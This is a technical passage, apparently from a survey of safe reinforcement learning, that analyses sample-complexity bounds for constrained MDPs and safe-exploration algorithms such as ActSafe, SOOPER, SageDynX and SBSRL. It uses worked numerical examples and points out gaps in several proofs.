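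With a cost limit, V* ≥ V^π can fail. For the robot that crosses a hall in two steps, the best safe policy drives fast through only a third of the crowds it meets, so its value on meeting a crowd is 0.73. Another safe policy starts slowly and never meets a crowd, so it could include the rule "drive fast in a crowd" without any risk, which would give it a value of 1 in that state. The proof no longer holds because the best safe policy is optimal from the start of the episode but not from every later state.

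*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a later method that reaches SAH³/ε² episodes for problems without a limit. The method handles a difficulty that doesn't arise with a simulator, which delivers a preset number of samples for each pair. Online, the number of visits to a pair depends on earlier outcomes. If the robot's first lobby crossings go badly, the planner avoids the lobby and the count stays low, so the count carries information about the outcomes.

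Zhang and colleagues therefore fix a *profile*, a record of the visit counts throughout learning. If the planner works backwards, fixing the profile makes the estimates for step h independent of the values from step h + 1 onwards. The proof then covers all possible profiles. A planner that enforces a shared budget directly doesn't work backwards, so this method fails too unless the algorithm changes.

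### Doubling, a price grid and bonuses

The algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang repeats these steps for K episodes:

1. It raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated cost of every state-action pair by a bonus that shrinks with more visits.
2. It plans T times with a price on cost, as Vaswani and colleagues do, and rounds the price to a grid after each round.
3. It runs the mixture of the T resulting policies for one episode.
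4. If the number of visits to some pair at some step has doubled since its last update, it replaces the estimate for that pair and step, using only the visits since that update.

At the end it returns the mixture of all K policies.

The Lagrange multiplier lets the planner use backward induction again, and the grid limits how many multiplier values the proof has to cover. For H = 10 and ε = 0.5, the grid for relaxed feasibility has about 160,000 points, ignoring constants. The number of grid points affects the sample count only through its logarithm.

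Doubling limits the number of profiles, which would grow exponentially with K if the model changed after every episode. With doubling, each estimate changes at most about log₂K times. In a problem with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that is at most about 23,000 changes in total over 10 million episodes. The logarithm of the number of profiles is then proportional to SAH, up to logarithmic factors. This does not change the order of the bound, because the proof bounds the sum of the errors over all SAH combinations of state, action and step, and bounding each error separately would produce the same factor.

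Right after an update, the estimate uses half of all visits so far, and just before the next update it uses a quarter. Discarding old visits therefore at most doubles the estimate's typical error.

The bonus for a pair with N visits behind its estimate is

$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{h+1})\,L}{N}}+c_2\,\frac{HL}{N},\qquad L=\ln\frac{200\,SAH^2K^2}{\delta},$$

where c₁ is about 51 and c₂ about 60. The variance in the first term keeps the power of H low, as in the bounds based on Bernstein's inequality. The second term matters for safety. With the sizes above, 10 million episodes and δ = 0.05, it exceeds 10 until N reaches about 3,000. An episode can't cost more than 10, so up to that point the forecast cost from there to the end of the episode is zero, and the forecast reward is the maximum. The planner is drawn to such pairs much as R-max is, whatever they really cost.

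### From regret to a returned policy

The returned mixture π̄ draws one of the K policies at random, so its expected reward and cost are the averages over all episodes:

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_k)\big),\qquad J_c(\bar\pi)-b=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-b\big).$$

The first sum is the regret. The model errors add at most order √(SAH³K) to each sum, up to logarithms, so their effect on the mixture is at most √(SAH³/K). The planning error is negligible with enough planning rounds T.

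For relaxed feasibility, the planning budget is b + ε/2. The mixture exceeds the limit by at most ε/2 plus the model error, so the guarantee holds once K is of order

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

In the simulator method, the looser budget ensured that the best safe policy would pass the planner's test. Here that policy would pass even without the looser budget, because the planner underestimates costs. The extra ε/2 in the budget instead keeps the Lagrange multiplier on the cost constraint at or below 2H/ε, however small the Slater gap is.

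Strict feasibility requires tightening the cost limit b by Δ = ζε/(2H), which is 2 × 0.5/20 = 0.05 for H = 10, ε = 0.5 and ζ = 2. We can bound the resulting loss in reward by mixing the best safe policy with the safest policy, which has an expected cost of b − ζ. If the safest policy has a weight of Δ/ζ = 2.5%, the mixture's expected cost is at least 0.05 below b. Its reward is lower than the best safe policy's by at most 2.5% of 10, or 0.25, which is half of ε.

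The average model error must now be no larger than Δ. Setting √(SAH³/K) equal to ζε/(2H) and leaving out the constant gives

$$K\approx\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

episodes. With 20 states and 5 actions, relaxed feasibility takes 400,000 episodes and strict feasibility 10 million. These formulas leave out a lot, however. The regret bound in the proof contains the square root of the fifth power of a logarithm. Even with a leading constant of 1, including that logarithm raises the count for relaxed feasibility to about 50 trillion episodes. Liu, Li and Yang report no experiments.

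The algorithm also needs ζ as an input. An owner who knows a safe policy and its cost can instead use that policy's margin, which is never larger than ζ. If that margin is 1, the count for strict feasibility rises to 40 million.

### Episodes against single samples

Liu, Li and Yang conclude that learning online is "as easy as" learning with a simulator. The problem and the units differ from those in the simulator example with γ = 0.9, although the numbers look identical.

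| | Simulator, fixed transitions | Online, transitions vary by step |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions to learn | 100 | 1,000 |
| Relaxed feasibility | 400,000 samples | 400,000 episodes, or 4 million steps |
| Strict feasibility | 10 million samples | 10 million episodes, or 100 million steps |
| Steps per distribution, relaxed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Steps per distribution, strict | 100,000 | 100,000 |

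The online learner takes ten times as many steps because it has ten times as many distributions to learn. The number of steps per distribution is the same, so the claim holds in that sense.

It is less convincing for a building that behaves the same at every step. A learner that knew this could pool its data across steps, but the algorithm keeps ten separate estimates. Liang (2021) notes in *Revisit Minimax Lower Bounds of Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that an older lower bound on regret for learning without a cost limit should intuitively translate to √(SAH²K). That would correspond to SAH²/ε² episodes, or 40,000 in the example. Liu, Li and Yang do not show that a learner with a cost limit can need that few episodes.

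This is easy to miss because papers define T differently. Liang writes the bound as √(H²SAT), where T is the number of episodes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2021) write the optimal regret the same way in *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, but their T is the number of samples. Over K episodes, T = HK, so their formula becomes √(SAH³K), which is √H times larger than Liang's bound.

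### Why rare states do little harm

It is surprising that doing without a simulator doesn't increase the order of the count, since some states may be very hard to reach.

The explanation is that the guarantee concerns only the total from the start of the episode. Suppose a policy visits a pair w times per episode on average. After K episodes of that policy, the estimate for the pair has an error of about 1/√(wK), and the error affects the forecast w times per episode. Its contribution is therefore about

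$$w\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{wK}}=\sqrt{\frac{w}{K}}.$$

A door that is open on one crossing in 200 provides 1/200 as much data as one that is always open, but contributes only 1/14 as much to the error. The bonuses are meant to make the learner try policies that would visit rare states more often.

A method that requires an accurate estimate for every state-action pair doesn't benefit from this. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) replaces the simulator with online data from one fixed exploring policy. N steps of this data replace only μ_min·N/2 simulator queries, where μ_min is the long-run frequency of the rarest pair. If that pair comes up once in 2,000 steps, the learner needs 4,000 steps to replace each query. The method also requires that the exploring policy keep returning to every pair.

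### A lower bound with a missing factor

Liu, Li and Yang's bound for relaxed feasibility is optimal up to logarithmic factors. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* proves that SAH³/ε² episodes are necessary when transitions vary by step, even without a cost limit.

The argument for strict feasibility is weaker. Liu, Li and Yang take the simulator lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, replace 1/(1 − γ) with H, and obtain SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). They then note that a simulator can generate whole episodes, so an online algorithm that beat this bound would also beat it with a simulator. That step is sound, but the original bound is on simulator queries, and each episode takes H of them. Taken literally, the argument rules out only anything below SAH⁴/(ε²ζ²) episodes. In the example, that is a million episodes, while the algorithm takes 10 million.

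A family of hard problems whose transitions vary by step, as in the proof without a cost limit, could probably recover the missing factor of H. Liu, Li and Yang don't give such a construction. Until someone does, the strict bound is plausibly optimal but not proven to be.

### What happens in the building meanwhile

Liu, Li and Yang motivate their work with accidents during training, such as collisions of self-driving cars, but their theorem guarantees strict feasibility only for the returned mixture, not for the policies the learner runs during training. The learner plans with costs that are too low, and tightening the constraint by 0.05 does little to correct this early on.

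By the same bound, the first k episodes exceed the limit by at most √(SAH³/k) − Δ on average, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the example, this is 3.1 for the first 10,000 episodes and 0.27 for the first million. It reaches zero only after 40 million episodes, four times the headline figure, because the 2 in the formula for Δ is squared. If the limit is 3 expected collisions per episode, the theorem allows an average of up to 6.1 collisions per episode over the first 10,000.

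Safe episodes can also offset unsafe ones in this measure. The returned mixture includes the early policies, and the later policies compensate for them on average by staying slightly below the limit. Someone who draws one policy from the mixture and deploys it permanently may therefore get one computed when the model was still inaccurate.

### Later work in 2026

An owner would usually prefer to install the last policy rather than the mixture, but guarantees for a single final policy require many more episodes. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) lists the regularized algorithm of Müller, Alatur and colleagues at order ε⁻¹⁴ episodes, compared with ε⁻² for the mixture. The 2026 paper extends last-policy guarantees beyond the tabular setting to linear CMDPs and more general function classes, without estimating a transition model.

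Other work replaces the table but still gives mixture-style guarantees, which hold on average over episodes. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in d unknown parameters, with known features. Regret and violation are both at most of order √(d²H³K), even if the rewards change between episodes. If the rewards stay fixed, reaching an average error of ε takes on the order of d²H³/ε² episodes. With d = 10, that is again 400,000 in the example, but for any number of states. The known rate is worse when the learner must find the features itself. In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), regret and violation grow as K^{3/4}, so halving the average error takes 16 times as many episodes.

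Other work limits the violations during learning. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) replaces the fixed tightening with one that starts large and shrinks as t^{−1/6}, where t is the episode number. The total violation then hardly grows with the number of episodes, even when safe episodes aren't allowed to offset unsafe ones. The tradeoff is a regret of order T^{5/6} after T episodes, so halving the average loss in reward takes 64 times as many episodes. The theorem applies only when T is large enough, and the proof treats the contribution of an initial stretch of episodes as a constant, however badly they go.

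To rule out violations altogether, the learner needs a safe policy to start from. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner need not know this policy's cost in advance, because it first estimates the cost by running the policy repeatedly. It then explores before it knows how the user weighs the objectives, and plans afterwards. With high probability, the policy it returns and every policy it runs while exploring are safe. Such exploration is slow if the starting policy's cost is only slightly below the limit. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, the learner first searches for a baseline policy whose cost is further below the limit. The paper bounds the reward lost during this search, in which every episode stays within the limit.

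## Continuous systems: exploring safely before choosing a policy

The bounds in the last section either grow with the number of states or depend on known features. A robot arm's states are continuous, so a learner can't rely on counting visits to each one. If the arm's dynamics are smooth, the error bands of a Gaussian process and its slowly growing information gain Γ can replace the counts. These tools bound the prediction error, but the learner still has to decide which of infinitely many policies are safe to try.

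### A certificate from stability

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) took an early approach based on control theory in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. They treat a state as safe if the current policy brings the system back from it to a goal state, such as a pendulum's upright position. The set of these states is the policy's *region of attraction*.

To find such a region, the learner uses a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like the height of a marble in a bowl. If every step from a state with v ≤ c lowers v, a system that starts in one of these states stays among them and converges to the goal.

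The learner doesn't know the next state exactly, so it computes an upper bound u_n(x) on the value of v there. It checks this bound on a grid in which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point, and requires

$$u_n(x)\;<\;v(x)-L\tau$$

at each grid point x. L bounds how fast the change in v can vary between neighbouring states. With L = 5 and τ = 0.01, v must fall by more than 0.05 at every grid point. The learner then picks the policy that passes this test on the largest set of states with v ≤ c. With probability at least 1 − δ, that set lies inside the policy's true region of attraction.

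The learner must know v, the Lipschitz constants and a policy that already stabilizes the system near the goal. The analysis also assumes that the learner can check every grid point and find the best policy exactly. With 100 points per coordinate, the grid has 10,000 points for a pendulum and 100 million for a system with four coordinates. The learner must also be able to take each measurement at any safe state and action it chooses, and As and colleagues object that this amounts to assuming a simulator. In simulation, Berkenkamp and colleagues trained a neural network to balance a pendulum without ever letting it fall.

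### Testing a policy against every plausible model

ActSafe (As et al.) limits the expected cost of an episode to b and certifies whole policies instead of states. It doesn't need a grid or a Lyapunov function.

After n episodes, let F_n be the set of all dynamics that lie within every error band computed so far. The worst-case cost of a policy π is

$$P_n(\pi)=\max_{f\in F_n}J_c(\pi,f).$$

If the bands are correct, the true dynamics belong to F_n, so the true cost is at most P_n(π). The learner starts with a set Π₀ of policies that it knows to be safe. It adds a policy π if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

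$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\;\le\;b,$$

where D bounds how much more π can cost than π′:

$$D(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\min\{L_c\Delta_h,\,2C_{\max}\}+H\,C_{\max}\min\{L_f\Delta_h/\sigma,\,1\}\Big].$$

Δ_h is the distance between the actions the two policies choose at step h. L_c and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics, C_max is the largest cost per step, and σ is the noise level. The first term covers the direct effect of a different action on cost, and the second covers its effect on later states.

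This bound allows only small expansions. For example, with H = 20, C_max = L_c = L_f = 1 and σ = 0.1, D is 0.02 + 4 = 4.02 for two policies that differ by 0.001 in every state. If the limit is 10, a policy with a worst-case cost of 6 can be used to certify only policies whose actions differ from its own by slightly less than 0.001. Reaching a policy whose actions differ by 0.5 would take about 500 expansions, even if every new policy had the same margin. D also averages over the true dynamics, which the learner doesn't know, so an implementation would have to replace D with an upper bound.

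To expand the set, the learner needs accurate cost forecasts for the policies already in it. ActSafe therefore ignores reward at first. In each episode, it simulates each certified policy under the plausible dynamics that make its expected total uncertainty largest, then runs the policy with the largest total. A learner that maximized reward from the start could get stuck. Suppose the best certified policy earns 7, and a policy at the edge of the set earns 6 but would help to certify one that earns 15. The learner would keep running the policy that earns 7 and might never certify the one that earns 15.

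After n* episodes, ActSafe stops exploring and returns the certified policy with the highest worst-case reward over all plausible dynamics. This approach is called *explore-then-commit*. As with SWEET, the same data can serve several tasks.

### The sample condition

The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, known reward and cost functions, Lipschitz continuous dynamics and costs, continuous policies, a nonempty initial set Π₀, and a known kernel with a bound B on the complexity of the dynamics. It compares the returned policy only with policies that the learner could reach from Π₀ in m expansions if it knew all costs to within ε. This comparison excludes any better safe policy that lies beyond a gap of unsafe ones.

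With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe runs is safe, and the returned policy earns within ε of the best reachable one. The number of exploration episodes is the smallest integer n* with

$$\frac{n^*}{\Gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4}\;\ge\;\frac{(m+1)\,H^6C^4}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{d\,\sigma_0^2}{\ln(1+\sigma_0^2/\sigma^2)},\qquad C=\frac{(1+\sqrt d)\max\{C_{\max},R_{\max},\sigma_0\}}{\sigma}.$$

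Here β_n is the width of the error bands in predicted standard deviations, d is the number of state coordinates, σ₀ bounds the initial uncertainty, and R_max is the largest reward per step. The theorem in the main text omits the division by σ in C, but the proof uses it. With σ = 0.1, including the division makes the right-hand side 10,000 times as large.

The powers are high because the proof applies the return-gap bound from Gaussian noise twice. Up to constants, the total uncertainty that the learner encounters per episode averages at most H√(Γ/N) over N episodes. The learner chose its policies with an optimistic model, so another certified policy might encounter up to HCβ times as much uncertainty in reality. Converting this uncertainty into an error in cost or reward multiplies it by HCβ again. Setting the result, H³C²β²√(Γ/N), equal to ε gives N = H⁶C⁴β⁴Γ/ε². Each of the m expansions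 takes N episodes, and another N episodes make the forecasts accurate for the final set.

The right-hand side is about 9 × 10¹³ for four coordinates, H = 20, one expansion, ε = 1, σ = 0.1 and all other bounds equal to 1. If Γ stayed at 20 and β at 8.1, as in the earlier error-band example, n* would be about 8 × 10¹⁸ episodes. Using 500 expansions instead of one, as in the policy example, would multiply this by 250, and doubling the horizon would multiply it by 64.

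A finite n* also isn't guaranteed for every kernel. Since β² grows about as fast as Γ, the left-hand side keeps rising only if Γ grows more slowly than the cube root of n. The squared exponential kernel meets this condition. The result is, according to As and colleagues, the first to combine safety with a finite sample count for model-based learning in continuous spaces, and its value lies in that combination rather than in the size of n*. The algorithm doesn't check whether it has learned enough, so someone has to calculate n* in advance.

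### From the theorem to camera images

As and colleagues tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. The learner explored for ten episodes and then had to swing the pendulum or pole upright. One baseline planned with the average model and ignored its errors, and another, OPAX, explored without a cost limit. Both baselines incurred costs during exploration and ActSafe did not, but ActSafe ended with a lower reward. For the pendulum, the limit on the expected cost of excessive speed was zero. Under the theorem's Gaussian noise, no policy could meet that limit exactly, because a large enough disturbance is always possible.

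These experiments departed from the theorem. Instead of expanding a set from Π₀, the learner searched directly for policies whose worst-case cost is at most b. A policy can pass this direct test without being close to any certified policy, so the policies that pass needn't be a subset of the original safe set, although As and colleagues describe them as one. They are still safe if the error bands are correct. But because the test doesn't use Π₀, at least one policy has to pass it under the initial model. The planner also approximated the worst case with the highest cost among a few simulated trajectories, and turned the cost limit into a large penalty.

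For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and used disagreement among the networks as the measure of uncertainty. The planner added a multiple of this disagreement to the cost. The theory requires a multiple large enough to cover the model error, but they treated it as a tunable setting. They also let the learner collect 200,000 of the 5 million steps of data without any safety requirement, because a randomly initialized network can't predict which actions are safe.

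In Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, each episode has 1,000 steps, and the limit on its total cost was 25. Across ten random seeds, ActSafe violated this limit much less than three baselines: CPO, a standard method without a learned model, and LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag, which learn from images. LAMBDA earned slightly more reward than ActSafe. On versions of the tasks with sparse rewards, ActSafe clearly outperformed a learner that optimized only for reward, and broke the limit once.

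A comparison on the cart and pole suggests that a cost limit can even speed up exploration. In a version with sparse rewards, ActSafe learned the task after a million steps of exploration. OPAX failed after a million steps and succeeded after 1.25 million. ActSafe has a smaller region to explore, which As and colleagues give as the reason.

### Earning reward while exploring

An explore-then-commit learner may collect no reward until exploration ends. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SOOPER, which pursues reward from the first episode. SOOPER needs a safe baseline, here called the *prior*, which an engineer could train in a simulator or on old data.

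SOOPER doesn't have to certify a whole policy before trying it, because it can switch to the prior in the middle of an episode. It studies problems with a discount factor γ and keeps a running total of the cost so far. Before each action a in state x at step t, it checks whether

$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c(x_i,a_i)+\gamma^t\,\bar Q(x,a)\;<\;b,$$

where Q̄ is a deliberately high forecast of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior. If the condition fails, the prior chooses the action instead.

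SOOPER computes Q̄ by simulating the prior in the average model and adding a penalty for uncertainty at every step. This avoids a search for the worst plausible dynamics, but the theorem requires a very large penalty. With γ = 0.95, four coordinates, σ = 0.1, β = 8.1 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the penalty is about 4,600 times the uncertainty. To keep the total penalty below 1, the uncertainty at a typical step must be below about 1/9,000 of the noise level.

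The planner learns in simulated episodes that end as soon as the condition fails. It then receives the lowest reward that the prior policy would earn from that point under any plausible dynamics, so it learns to avoid switching to the prior policy whenever it can earn more by not switching. A bonus for uncertain states and actions encourages exploration. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods work because the planner needs no separate cost constraint.

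Wendl and colleagues state that with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of every episode is at most b. This guarantee seems to have a gap if outcomes are random. Suppose the limit is 10, and after one step the robot finds the building quiet or busy with equal probability. The prior's expected cost is 2 in the quiet building and 14 in the busy one, so its average of 8 meets the limit. In the quiet building, the rule lets the learned policy incur a cost of almost 10. In the busy building, the prior takes over and still costs 14. The average can then be almost 12, even with an exact model. The learner could avoid this by keeping its expected cost in either building within a fixed margin of the prior's, in this case 10 − 8 = 2.

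The reward guarantee is a bound on cumulative regret. After K episodes, the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy is at most of order

$$\Gamma_{K\log K}^{7/2}\,\sqrt K .$$

If Γ stayed at 20, the average loss would fall below 1 after about 1.3 billion episodes, ignoring constants. For the bound to imply that the average loss approaches zero, Γ must grow more slowly than about the seventh root of K, a stricter requirement than ActSafe's cube root. Like other regret bounds, this one doesn't show when to stop.

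Unlike ActSafe's theorem, this one compares the learner with the best safe policy overall. It relies on the strong assumption that, from *every* state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than the best safe policy's. Otherwise the check might keep interrupting the best policy in states where the prior is more dangerous. The learner must also know the Lipschitz constants and the kernel bound B, and the proof assumes that the learner exactly computes the cost forecast and the best policy in the simulated problem.

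In the experiments, ensembles of neural networks again replaced the Gaussian process. On five simulated tasks, with five seeds each, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior with altered dynamics and then continued training with the true ones. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and with two methods that don't guarantee safety while learning. SOOPER kept the measured average cost within the limit throughout learning on all five tasks, and no other method that did so on a given task clearly outperformed it.

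Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior came from a physics simulator. Over five runs, the car stayed within the cost limit and ended with about twice the prior's reward.

### Learning without resets

ActSafe and SOOPER both reset the system at the start of each episode, but a drone can't be reset in mid-flight. *Model predictive control* suits systems like this. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out part of the plan, then replans from the current state. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, required every plan to end in a known safe set. If the next planning problem has no solution, the controller can finish the previous plan and remain safe. Their method guarantees safety with high probability, but As and colleagues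 point out that it doesn't guarantee near-optimal reward.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) adds that guarantee. Its limits, like SafeMDP's, must hold at every step. A plan is allowed only if it meets the limits and ends in the safe set for all plausible dynamics and all possible disturbances. This requires a known bound η̄ on the noise, which rules out Gaussian noise.

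Exploration then runs into a difficulty. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics can't be sure of reaching the state it wants to measure. Prajapat and colleagues show that this doesn't matter. The learner looks for a permissible plan that, under at least one plausible model, leads to a state and action where the error band is at least ε_d wide. If the system follows the predicted path closely, the learner measures near the intended place. If the system strays far from the path, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, so the learner gains information there. In either case it takes at least one measurement where the band is at least ε_c wide, provided that

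$$\varepsilon_d=\varepsilon_c+L_w(\varepsilon_c+\bar\eta)\sum_{k=0}^{H_c-1}(L+L_w)^k .$$

H_c is the length of the plan, L is the Lipschitz constant of the system under the policy, and L_w is the Lipschitz constant of the band's width. Suppose the plan has 20 steps, L_w = 0.1, and ε_c and η̄ are both 1 mm. If L = 1, ε_d is about 12 mm, but if L = 1.5, it is 4 metres. The learner would then stop exploring as soon as no plan leads to a band at least 4 metres wide, long before it had a useful model. Other Lipschitz arguments have the same exponential growth.

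The number of exploratory plans is at most the largest integer n* that satisfies

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\,\Gamma_{n^*}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon_c^2}\cdot\frac{8H_c}{\ln(1+H_c/\sigma^2)},$$

where Γ covers all the measurements from n* plans. With ε_c = σ = 0.1, H_c = 20 and the same values of Γ and β as before, this gives about 2.8 million plans, or 55 million steps. The count is far lower than ActSafe's partly because ε_c measures the accuracy of a single predicted step, while ActSafe's ε measures the reward of a whole episode. The horizon enters mainly through the relation between ε_c and the final accuracy.

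The task may not require learning all the dynamics that the system can safely reach. SageDynX, the version that maximizes reward, therefore compares two plans at each stage. The optimistic plan has the highest reward under any plausible dynamics and must be safe under only one of them. The pessimistic plan must be safe under all of them, and its value is a lower bound on its true reward. The learner explores until the two plans' values differ by at most Kε, where K is a constant, and it replans after each useful measurement without first returning to the safe set.

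With probability at least 1 − δ, the system never violates its limits, the algorithm stops after at most n* iterations, and the returned policy is within Kε of the best. Unlike ActSafe, SageDynX can therefore stop early on an easy problem. Here too, "best" means the best among policies that keep a margin of ε to every limit and that the learner can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. The tolerance ε also has a minimum, which grows in proportion to the noise bound.

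The learner must start with a safe set that some known policy never leaves, and must already know the dynamics inside that set to within ε_c. It must also be able to steer the system between any two states in the set. The proof assumes exact solutions to the optimistic, pessimistic and exploration problems, each of which involves the whole set of plausible dynamics. In practice, Prajapat and colleagues use a finite number of sampled models and restrict the planner to simple feedback rules.

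They also prove a lower bound, which applies even when the next state depends only on the action. For the squared exponential kernel and n_x state coordinates, the upper and lower bounds grow as

$$\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{2n_x}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{n_x/2}.$$

The dependence on 1/ε² is therefore unavoidable, but the logarithmic terms might still be improved. With four coordinates and ε = 0.01, these terms alone make the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 9,500.

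Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on models of a drone with six state coordinates and a racing car with four, using ten seeds each. Both tasks required following a reference path within fixed boundaries. One baseline never updated its model, and the other explored for 500 steps with the drone or 1,000 with the car before pursuing reward. SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either baseline. For the car, it calculated a control sequence in about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use. The reward guarantee covers only a fixed planning horizon. A car that drives well over each stretch of that length may still fall far short of the best possible performance over a whole race.

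## A stopping rule built from sampled models

Of ActSafe, SOOPER and SageDynX, only SageDynX uses its data to determine when to stop, and its theory excludes Gaussian noise. At ICML 2026, Vignola and colleagues presented Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), an algorithm with a stopping test for systems that have Gaussian noise and a limit on the expected cost of each episode.

The algorithm also replaces ActSafe's search for the worst plausible dynamics with a check of each policy in a finite number of sampled models. Vignola and colleagues prove how many models are enough.

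### Choosing a policy for the next episode

Before the first episode, SBSRL draws M functions at random from the Gaussian process prior. Each function is a complete model of the dynamics, with a definite prediction for every state and action. Before episode n, SBSRL looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\;J_r(\pi,\mu_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f_n^m)\le b-\Delta\ \text{ for } m=1,\dots,M,\qquad J_{u_n}(\pi,\mu_n)\ge\theta_n .$$

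Here μ_n is the Gaussian process's mean prediction, f_n^m is the m-th sampled model, and Δ is the tightening. J_{u_n}(π, μ_n) is the total epistemic uncertainty along an episode simulated in the mean model, and the *exploration threshold* θ_n is the minimum value of this total that SBSRL requires.

SBSRL runs the policy for one episode and updates the Gaussian process. It then *clips* the sampled models by moving any prediction outside the new error band to the band's nearest edge. When no policy meets all the conditions, SBSRL stops learning, solves the problem once more without the exploration requirement, and returns the result.

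Suppose the limit is 10, the tightening is 1 and the exploration threshold is 0.3. The learner has three sampled models and can choose among four policies:

| Policy | Forecast reward | Cost in models 1, 2 and 3 | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7, 8, 8 | 0.1 |
| B | 10 | 6, 8.5, 7 | 0.4 |
| C | 8 | 5, 6, 6 | 0.6 |
| D | 15 | 7, 9.5, 8 | 0.8 |

D fails because its cost in model 2 is above 9. A has the highest reward among the others, but an episode with A would add too little information, so SBSRL runs B. Suppose the new data narrows the error bands, and clipping lowers D's cost in model 2 to 8.8. D then meets every condition, so SBSRL runs it next. SBSRL stops learning and returns D once the uncertainty of all four policies is below the threshold.

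SOOPER encourages exploration with a bonus for uncertainty, and the size of the bonus strongly affects which policy is favoured. In the first episode of this example, a bonus of 5 per unit of uncertainty would favour A, and a bonus of 20 would favour C, the policy with the lowest reward. SBSRL's requirement has no effect when the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough, as D is in the second episode.

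When exploring without regard to reward, the method of Prajapat and colleagues searches for a single state and action with a wide error band. SBSRL instead adds up the uncertainty over the whole episode, so many slightly uncertain steps can count as much as one very uncertain step.

### How many models are enough

The safety proof requires one sampled model that is κ-close to the true dynamics f, meaning that its prediction differs from f by at most κ in each coordinate, at every state and action. The lemma comes from *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025).

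The first ingredient is the probability that a random function g from a Gaussian process with mean zero stays within κ of zero everywhere. The *small-ball exponent* φ(κ) expresses this probability as e^{−φ(κ)}. The true dynamics differ from the prior guess by some function h, so the sample has to land near h instead of near zero. This is less likely, but only by a known factor:

$$\Pr\big(|g(z)-h(z)|<\kappa\ \text{for every } z\big)\;\ge\;e^{-\|h\|^2/2}\,e^{-\varphi(\kappa)} ,$$

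where ‖h‖ is the kernel's measure of how complicated h is. The learner knows that it is at most B.

The reason is easiest to see with a single number in place of a function. Let g be a standard normal variable and h = 2. The density of g at 2 + x is e^{−2}·e^{−2x} times its density at x. In an interval centred on zero, x and −x have the same density, and the average of e^{−2x} and e^{2x} is at least 1. The chance that g falls within κ of 2 is therefore at least e^{−2} (about 13.5%) times the chance that it falls within κ of 0.

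The learner draws each of the d state coordinates independently, so their probabilities multiply. One sample is then κ-close with probability at least p = e^{−d(B²/2 + φ(κ))}, and all M samples miss with probability at most (1 − p)^M. Setting this to δ gives

$$M\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d\,(B^2/2+\varphi(\kappa))}\big)}\;\approx\;\ln\frac1\delta\;e^{\,d\,(B^2/2+\varphi(\kappa))} .$$

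With B = 2, δ = 0.05 and a small-ball exponent of 3, this is about 66,000 models for two state coordinates and 1.5 billion for four. The learner can draw these models without moving the robot, so they require only computation, but it has to simulate every candidate policy in each of them.

An exponent of 3 is also optimistic. A result in van der Vaart and van Zanten's *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors* (2008) shows why a flexible kernel leads to a large exponent. Suppose N functions have norm at most 1 and any two differ by at least 2κ somewhere. A sample can't be within κ of two of them at once, so the probabilities that it falls within κ of each function sum to at most 1. Each probability is at least e^{−1/2}·e^{−φ(κ)}, so φ(κ) is at least ln N − 1/2. With a million such functions, the exponent is at least 13.3, and the formula gives at least 60 trillion models for two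 coordinates.

A smaller κ allows more such functions. Prajapat and colleagues bound the exponent for two common kernels. If the model has D inputs, counting states and actions together, the exponent for the squared exponential kernel is at most a constant times (ln(1/κ))^{D+1}. For the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions and has a smoothness parameter ν, the bound is a constant times (1/κ)^{D/ν}. If ν equals D, halving κ doubles this bound, which roughly squares the number of models.

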